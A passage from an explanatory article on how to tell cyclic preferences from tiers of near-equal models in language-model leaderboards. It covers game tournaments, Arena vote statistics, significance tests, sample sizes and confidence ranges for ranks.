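A cycle across several games can also come from the choice of games. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *CodeClash*, had eight language models write and revise programs that competed in six games. Each pair played ten tournaments per game. The ratings put the three strongest models in four different orders:

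| Order | Games |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3, GPT-5 | BattleSnake, Core War, RobotRumble |
| o3, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Halite |
| GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Poker |
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 | RoboCode |

If each game counts as one voter, Claude beats o3 four to two, o3 beats GPT-5 four to two, and Claude and GPT-5 tie. Dropping any one of the three games in the first row breaks the tie in GPT-5's favour and creates a cycle. This cycle would have the same cause as the one among coding, writing and maths prompts, and it doesn't require one style to counter another. It would be fragile, because three of the six orders depend on rating gaps of less than 25 points.

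Core War is a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to write a series of programs for it, each evolved to defeat earlier ones. Many cycles appeared when each new program was evolved against only the one before it. A program tuned to beat one opponent can easily have a weakness that an older program exploits. Evolving each program against up to ten earlier ones reduced the number of cycles by 77%. But the same language model wrote all the programs, so these cycles are not evidence of cycles between models.

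Even 500 games per pair may not be enough to separate cycles from near-ties. *Alpha-Kitten* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) compared 50 programs that had learned the card game Exploding Kittens, mostly by playing against copies of themselves. Among the top 20, 15% of triples were cycles. Triples of exactly equal players would form cycles about 25% of the time, however many games they played, so the 15% could come from real cycles, a tier of closely matched players, or both.

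A comparison of training methods gives clearer evidence that results depended on the opponent. Programs that had often trained against fixed outside opponents were the hardest for outsiders, including two language models, to beat, but their average rank was 17.7 out of 20 in a playoff among the trained programs. In the 50-program tournament, the program that won the most games ranked eighth by number of opponents beaten.

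### Skipping games between pairs that seem settled

Game Arena has since grown to ten games and no longer plays the same number of matches for every pair of models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler that fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results of each game. Once the fit shows with more than 95% confidence which of two language models is stronger, the scheduler schedules fewer further matches between them. This reduced the number of matches by 61.7%.

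The saving is sensible for ranking models but makes some cycles harder to find. In the earlier cycle with win rates of 90%, 90% and 51%, the Bradley-Terry fit puts A far above C, so the scheduler would soon assign fewer games between them, though those games are needed to confirm the cycle.

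## How can tiers of ability be told apart from cyclic preferences?

Whether a cycle appears in a table of results depends partly on chance, so a cycle alone can't show whether close models are equal or truly beat each other in a circle. The sizes of the wins and the number of votes behind them are better evidence.

### Two worlds with four models

Imagine two worlds in which model A beats each of B, C and D 70% of the time. In the first, B, C and D are equal and form a tier. In the second, B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, each 60% of the time. In each world, a study collects a separate set of votes on each of the six pairs, with an odd number of votes per set so that no pair can tie.

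With 25 votes per pair, a model with a true win rate of 60% gets the majority in 84.6% of studies. All three majorities in the cycle therefore match the true preferences in 0.846³ = 60.6% of studies, and a cycle in the opposite direction appears in another 0.4%.

| Result of the study | Votes per pair | B, C and D equal | B, C and D in a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats all three | 25 | 95% | 95% |
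| Cycle among B, C and D | 25 | 25% | 61% |
| Cycle among B, C and D | 401 | 25% | over 99.9% |
| Cycle with every win at 55% or more | 401 | 0.002% | 94% |

A single small study provides only weak evidence. If someone initially thinks the two worlds are equally likely, finding a cycle with 25 votes per pair should raise their probability of the circular world to 71%, and finding no cycle should lower it to 34%.

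With 401 votes per pair, finding no cycle practically rules out cyclic preferences. But a cycle is only four times as likely under cyclic preferences as among equal models, because equal models form one a quarter of the time however many votes there are.

When equal models form a cycle by chance, more votes do make the wins smaller. The winners' average share is 58% with 25 votes, which looks much like a real cycle of 60% wins, but only 52% with 401 votes. A cycle in which every win reaches 55% would therefore be very hard to explain by chance with 401 votes, as the last row of the table shows.

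### Seven steps

Anyone trying to find out which kind of world a win matrix came from can take these steps in order:

1. Name the voters, meaning whatever decided each comparison.
2. Publish the win rate and the number of votes for every pair, with ties listed separately.
3. Test each of the leader's wins.
4. Test all three links of any suspected cycle.
5. Test by simulation whether one score per model fits the results.
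6. Add votes on the pairs that remain in doubt.
7. Split the votes by prompt type, user group, metric and judge.

The first step matters because the later tests treat votes as independent, and many are not. On the finance benchmark, 45 settings behaved more like five voters. If each user casts ten votes on the same pair, and those votes have a correlation of 0.2, then 2,800 votes carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

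Ties need their own column because leaving them out can make a preference held by few voters look unanimous. *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (2016) gives the example of 100 voters, where one prefers a to b and 99 are indifferent. a beats b by the usual definition, and a table of only decisive votes would show a 100% win rate for a.

### Testing the leader and the links

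Establishing that a model is the Condorcet winner requires a significance test of each of its wins. With 25 votes per pair, a win is significant at the one-sided 5% level if the model gets at least 18 of them. In the two invented worlds, A gets at least 18 votes against a given rival in 51% of studies, but against all three rivals in only 13%. A small study will therefore usually find the right winner, but not all of that model's wins will be significant. About 60 votes per pair would give an 80% chance that all three are.

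Because every one of the leader's wins must pass the test, the 5% threshold needs no further correction for the number of rivals. If the researchers chose the leader because it came first in the same data, they can safely adjust for that by dividing the 5% by the number of models.

The number of votes needed rises quickly as the margins shrink. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026) discusses a bound in which each pair contributes to the total in proportion to one over its squared margin. A leader that wins 55% of the time has a margin of 5 points above half, compared with 20 points for one that wins 70%, so it needs about sixteen times as many votes, or 960 per pair against three rivals.

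A cycle of three models also needs good evidence for every link. If two links are firm and the third could go either way, the models may simply have an order. Biologists have tested cycles one link at a time for decades, and Toyoda cites such studies of food choices by honey bees and grey jays.

To find how many votes a cycle of 55% wins requires, suppose that we want an 80% chance of establishing it. All three tests have to pass, so each needs a chance of 0.8^(1/3), or 92.8%. A win passes at the 5% level if it is 1.645 standard errors above half, and for it to do so 92.8% of the time, the true rate must be another 1.463 standard errors higher. The standard deviation of a single vote is 0.500 at a win rate of 50% and 0.497 at 55%, which gives

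n = ((1.645 × 0.500 + 1.463 × 0.497) / 0.05)² ≈ 960 votes per pair,

or about 2,900 for the triple. The same calculation for other cycles gives the second column of this table:

| True win rate in the cycle | Votes per pair, triple named in advance | Votes per pair, triple picked from 4 models | Votes per pair, triple picked from 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 240 | 340 | 650 |
| 55% | 960 | 1,370 | 2,600 |
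| 52% | 6,000 | 8,600 | 16,300 |

Few leaderboards have this many votes on each pair. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,374,996 votes that Chatbot Arena had collected by September 2024. The votes covered 3,455 pairs of models, with an average of about 400 per pair, and a fifth of them were ties. The average pair has enough votes to establish a cycle in which each model beats the next 60% of the time, but not one in which it wins 55% of the time.

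### Picking a triple after seeing the data

The numbers in the last two columns of the table are higher because the clearest cycle found by searching many triples will look stronger than it is.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of triples. With more than eight models, dividing by twice the number of pairs gives a less strict threshold. The number is doubled because either model in a pair could win. For 20 models, the divisor is 380 instead of 1,140. This correction is enough because any cycle made of significant wins is real if all the significant wins in the table are correct.

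No correction is needed if the choice of triple did not depend on the results within it. In the invented worlds, someone might test B, C and D because A beat all three. That choice uses only A's results, which contain no information about how B, C and D did against each other.

Picking the triple with one part of the votes and testing it on the other part avoids this problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the same kind of exaggeration in benchmark scores by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The top model's score was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points, because the top place tends to go to a model that was lucky as well as good. The paper's correction for this selection reduced the error to 0.7 points.

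### Does one score per model fit?

Showing that models don't lie on a single scale takes fewer votes than establishing a cycle. If each of three models beats the next in a circle 55% of the time, the log-odds around the triple add up to 0.60 instead of zero, as they would on a single scale. About 260 votes per pair would give an 80% chance of showing that the sum is not zero, compared with 960 to establish the cycle. But soft intransitivity can also produce a nonzero sum.

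To test a whole table, a researcher can compare its results with simulated ones, as Xing did for the cyclic share of the Arena votes. Xing also calculated a standard measure of misfit for those votes, which was 70.6. Votes that truly followed a single scale would give about 43 on average, and the simulations gave a p-value of 0.007.

Another approach is to test how well the scores predict new comparisons. Huang and colleagues, who filtered MT-Bench prompts by their number of cycles, fitted Bradley-Terry scores to some of the comparisons and used them to predict the rest. They also predicted the rest from each pair's own win rate, which can represent a cycle. The Bradley-Terry predictions were slightly better on average.

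This result is weaker evidence for a single scale than it may seem. Twenty models have 190 separate win rates but only 19 independent differences in score, so sampling noise affects the win rates more. A real cycle could be too small to make up for the extra noise.

The same analysis shows how filtering can hide a poor fit. Huang and colleagues combined the prediction test with three other checks, and called a category of questions likely to be misfitted if at least two of the four indicated a problem. With GPT-5 as judge, two of the eight categories met this criterion before filtering and none did afterwards.

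Even a perfect fit does not show that the scale measures ability. Xing points out that a consistent preference for concise answers or familiar formats adds a fixed bonus to each model's strength.

### Adding votes

A second batch of votes tests a cycle directly. Three equal models that formed a cycle in the first batch will repeat it in the same direction only one time in eight. In the circular world, a second batch of 401 votes per pair would almost always repeat it. The votes have to be new because resampling old results, as in the Werewolf study, adds no information about the models.

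The new votes should also come from the same mix of users and prompts for every pair of models, and should cover pairs whose scores are far apart.

Another problem is that checking the results repeatedly while votes come in makes false positives more likely. If two models are equal and someone runs an ordinary two-sided 5% test after each fifth of the votes, the chance that at least one test shows a significant difference is about 14%. A study can avoid this by fixing the number of votes in advance or by using intervals that allow for repeated checks. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) develops such intervals, which it calls "anytime-valid", for leaderboards.

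### Splitting the votes

Splitting the data can reveal opposed groups with far fewer votes than it takes to detect their cycle in the overall win rates. In the earlier example with coding, writing and maths prompts, A beat B on 70% of coding and maths prompts but only 16% of writing prompts, so its overall win rate was 52%. Establishing a cycle of 52% wins takes about 6,000 votes per pair. But with 30 votes on each type of prompt, the difference between 70% and 16% would be about five standard errors.

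This works only if the researchers choose a division that matters. Splitting the same votes by language might show nothing.

Splitting the votes also makes each group smaller and creates more groups in which a cycle can appear by chance. If three models are equal and we divide their votes into four groups, at least one group will contain a cycle 68% of the time. Testing whether a pair's win rate differs between groups is therefore better than looking for cycles in each group separately.

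The main explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | With more votes | After splitting | What it means for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier of near-equal models | Win rates settle close to 50% | They are close to 50% in each group too | The order within the tier matters little |
| Noise hiding a real order | At least one link of the cycle reverses | Most groups lean towards the same order | More votes will give the order |
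| Opposed voter groups | The cycle remains if the mix of voters stays the same | Groups have consistent but different orders | Each group needs its own ranking |
| Inconsistent judges | The cycle may remain if the errors are systematic | One judge contradicts itself on single prompts, and other judges may not | The judge or its instructions need to change |
| Opponent-dependent play | The cycle remains | It recurs across groups of games, though nobody disputes who won | The best choice depends on the opponent |

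More than one explanation can be true at once. The most misleading combination is a group of models that look equal overall because opposing votes cancel out. For example, two models can each win half of all votes when one wins 80% of programmers' votes and the other wins 80% of writers' votes. Users in either group would still notice the difference between the models.

A strong cycle can rule out opposed groups of voters as the cause. A consistent voter can support at most two of a cycle's three links, so the three win rates can't add up to more than 200% if the same voters decide every pair. Opposed groups could therefore produce the circular world's three 60% wins, which add up to 180%, but not three 70% wins, which add up to 210%.

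Cycles from a single judge have no such limit. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) describes a model in which each competitor has three qualities and wins a contest by being better on at least two, and proves that this rule can produce cycles of practically any strength. A very strong cycle therefore suggests that the cycle comes from how each comparison is decided, through conflicting criteria or styles of play, or that different voters decided different pairs.

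### How researchers find tiers

Researchers usually find tiers by clustering models or by comparing confidence intervals. Ameli and colleagues clustered models using the Arena votes. Their statistical model estimates each language model's average strength and how much the difference between any two models varies. They define the distance between two models as the gap in average strength divided by the standard deviation of that difference. They then group the closest models and keep merging the closest groups until only one is left.

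The last division among the top 100 models separated ChatGPT-4o and an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro from the other 98. Those 98 split further into four groups, which mostly followed the ranking.

This kind of clustering always produces groups, even if the models are evenly spaced, so it can't show by itself that there are tiers. One check would be to run it on simulated votes for evenly spaced models and compare the gaps between groups with those in the real data. The average strengths, like Bradley-Terry scores, can't distinguish a tier from a cycle.

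Confidence intervals show which differences the data can establish. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, counts every model that scores above the lower end of the leader's 95% interval as indistinguishable from the leader. This is easy to read but ignores the uncertainty in the other models' scores. If two scores are independent and equally uncertain, a model just below the cutoff is only about 1.4 standard errors of the difference behind the leader, too little to be significant at the 5% level.

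Requiring two 95% intervals not to overlap, by contrast, is too strict. Under the same assumptions, intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, so two models can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap.

Testing the difference itself avoids both errors. Ameli and colleagues give another reason to test differences when models are ranked by votes. Adding the same number to every Bradley-Terry score changes no prediction, so only the differences between scores have a well-defined uncertainty.

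Tests of all the differences between models can be used to give each model a range of possible ranks. Suppose that, in a field of 20 models, three are significantly better than a given model and ten are significantly worse. That model ranks between 4th and 10th. *Rank Confidence Sequences* describes a version that applies the Holm correction to all the tests, so that the ranges are reliable for the whole leaderboard at once.

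Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues get their ranges by drawing tasks at random. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, had 173 entries at the time, with two tied for first place at 79.2%. The researchers drew 268 tasks 5,000 times and ranked the entries again after each draw. Each of the two leaders came first in only about 30% of the draws, and the middle 80% of their ranks ran from 1 to 6.

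Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues form tiers by starting at the top and adding entries as long as all the ranges in the tier share at least one rank. This put 13 entries in the top tier. Wider ranges, such as 95% instead of 80%, could enlarge that tier but not shrink it. Using 268 tasks instead of 500 also makes ranks less stable, which tends to make tiers larger.

According to the paper, the order of models within a tier is unresolved, but the models need not be equal. If the 13 entries differ slightly in ability, adding enough tasks to the benchmark will eventually separate them, but the tier will remain if they are practically equal and well ahead of the rest.

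Close votes can also mean that voters failed to notice a difference. Xing argues that votes alone cannot separate an unnoticed difference from real equality, but that the time people take to decide may help. In an experiment with 25 people and 31,854 choices, participants judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The choice itself revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference. It is uncertain how well this method would work for long answers from language models, since the experiment tested perception.

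### Why "indistinguishable" is not transitive

A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, even though A clearly beats C. This can happen when all three models lie on a single scale, without any cycle. Suppose A beats B 54% of the time, and B beats C at the same rate. On a Bradley-Terry scale, A then beats C 58% of the time. With 200 votes per pair and results exactly at these rates, the 54% wins are not statistically significant, but the 58% win is.

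Grouping such models from the top down puts A and B in one tier and C in the next. Grouping them from the bottom up puts B and C together and leaves A alone. Neither grouping describes the models well, because a tier needs small differences inside it and larger ones at its edges, and these three models are evenly spaced.

The same pattern can arise when voters themselves declare ties. Ameli and colleagues use a model from 1967 in which a voter calls a tie if the difference they perceive is below a threshold. Suppose that A, B and C are 0.5 apart on the scale of strength and the threshold is 1. The model then gives these results:

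| Pair | First model wins | Tie | Second model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| B and C | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| A and C | 50% | 38% | 12% |

The most common verdict is a tie for A and B, a tie for B and C, and a win for A over C. Huang and colleagues' filter treats this pattern like a cycle, so it may remove prompts on which the judge is consistent but several answers are close.

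A second pattern, in which A beats B and B beats C but A ties with C, is harder to reconcile with a single scale. If the first two differences each exceed the threshold, the difference between A and C must be larger still, so A and C should not tie. Studies that count contradictions should report the two patterns separately, since only the second suggests a problem with the scale or the judge.

### Testing for order and for closeness

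A claim that models form an order, or that some of them share a tier, needs a test that could show it to be false. It is not enough to have found no cycle in the first case or no difference in the second.

To confirm an order, Toyoda's test adds up the evidence against every possible cycle, taking each triple of models in both directions. Each pairwise result that contradicts a cycle adds roughly the square of its distance from 50%, measured in standard errors. If the smallest total is above 4.23, the test confirms an order at the 5% level. This threshold doesn't rise with the number of models, because every triple has to pass. For three models where the stronger one in each pair has a true win rate of 55%, the test needs about 850 votes per pair to confirm the order 80% of the time, close to the 960 needed to establish a cycle of the same strength.

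Three equal models would rarely pass either test, however many votes they received. To establish that they form a tier, researchers have to choose the largest difference they are willing to ignore, then show that every win rate within the tier is inside that limit. If the limit is five percentage points from 50%, about 1,200 votes per pair give an 80% chance of showing this when the models are exactly equal. A separate test should show that the tier's members differ from the models above and below it.

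### One field that fits both descriptions

The circular world contains a real cycle, but also has one strong model above three with equal scores. A wins 70% of its comparisons, while B, C and D each win an average of 43%. These averages, and therefore the Bradley-Terry scores, are the same in the world where B, C and D are equal. Any method that finds tiers from the scores will therefore find the same tiers in both worlds.

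The models' average strengths can therefore show one dominant model above a close group, even when the results within that group show cyclic preferences.

Whether B, C and D count as a tier depends on the definition. They count if a tier means models with similar scores, but not if it means that every pair's win rate is within five points of 50%, because each model in the cycle beats the next 60% of the time. If those win rates were 52%, the three models would be a tier by both definitions and still form a real cycle, though few users would notice it.

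The stronger cycle affects people who can't use A. If B, C and D are equal, it doesn't matter which one they choose, or whether one is withdrawn. If the three form a cycle, the best choice depends on which models are available, even though all three have the same score. Without D, B is ahead of C; without B, C is ahead of D; and without C, D is ahead of B.
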